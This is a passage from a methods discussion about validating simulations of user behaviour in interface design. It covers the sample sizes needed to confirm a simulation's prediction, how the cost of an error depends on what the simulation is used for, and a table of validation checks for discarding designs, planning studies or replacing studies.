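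Showing that the simulation was accurate takes far more people than showing that the feature works. Suppose the simulation predicts a drop from 26% to 22% and is exactly right. To have an 80% chance of confirming the size of the drop to within 2 points, a team needs about 7,800 independent decisions per group, more than four times as many as it needs to detect the drop. Most teams can't collect that many for one feature, but they can at least report the gap between prediction and result with an uncertainty interval, and build up evidence over several studies.

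A simulation needs more checks when a mistake would have worse consequences. A designer who wrongly discards one of 32 possible screens loses only a decent idea. If the designer uses the simulation to plan a study, the study will still show what people do. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present their virtual experiments this way, as a source of hypotheses. If the simulation replaces the study, nobody will catch the mistake before reviewers start approving real requests.

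| Check | To discard designs | To plan a study | To replace a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter recovery | For average effects | For average effects and the spread between people | For both, and for individuals if the agent adapts |
| Model recovery | If rival models rank the designs differently | If rival models imply different sample sizes | Always |
| Patterns not used in fitting | For the outcome that decides the ranking | For the outcome the study will measure | For every outcome that matters in use |
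| Held-out people | Optional | Required, since the spread sets the sample size | Required, with people like the future users |
| Held-out feature, against both baselines | If a discarded design contains an untested feature | Optional, if the plan uses the smallest effect worth finding | Required, for several features of the same kind |
| Retest reliability | Optional | If the study has several sessions | Required, over the period of use |
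| Ranking under other assumptions | Required: the design must lose throughout | Required: plan for the worst believable case | Required: the same design must win throughout |
| Features that make no difference | If the agent adapts | If the agent adapts | If the agent adapts |
| Written prediction tested on people | Optional | The planned study is the test | Required, with repeated success on similar designs |
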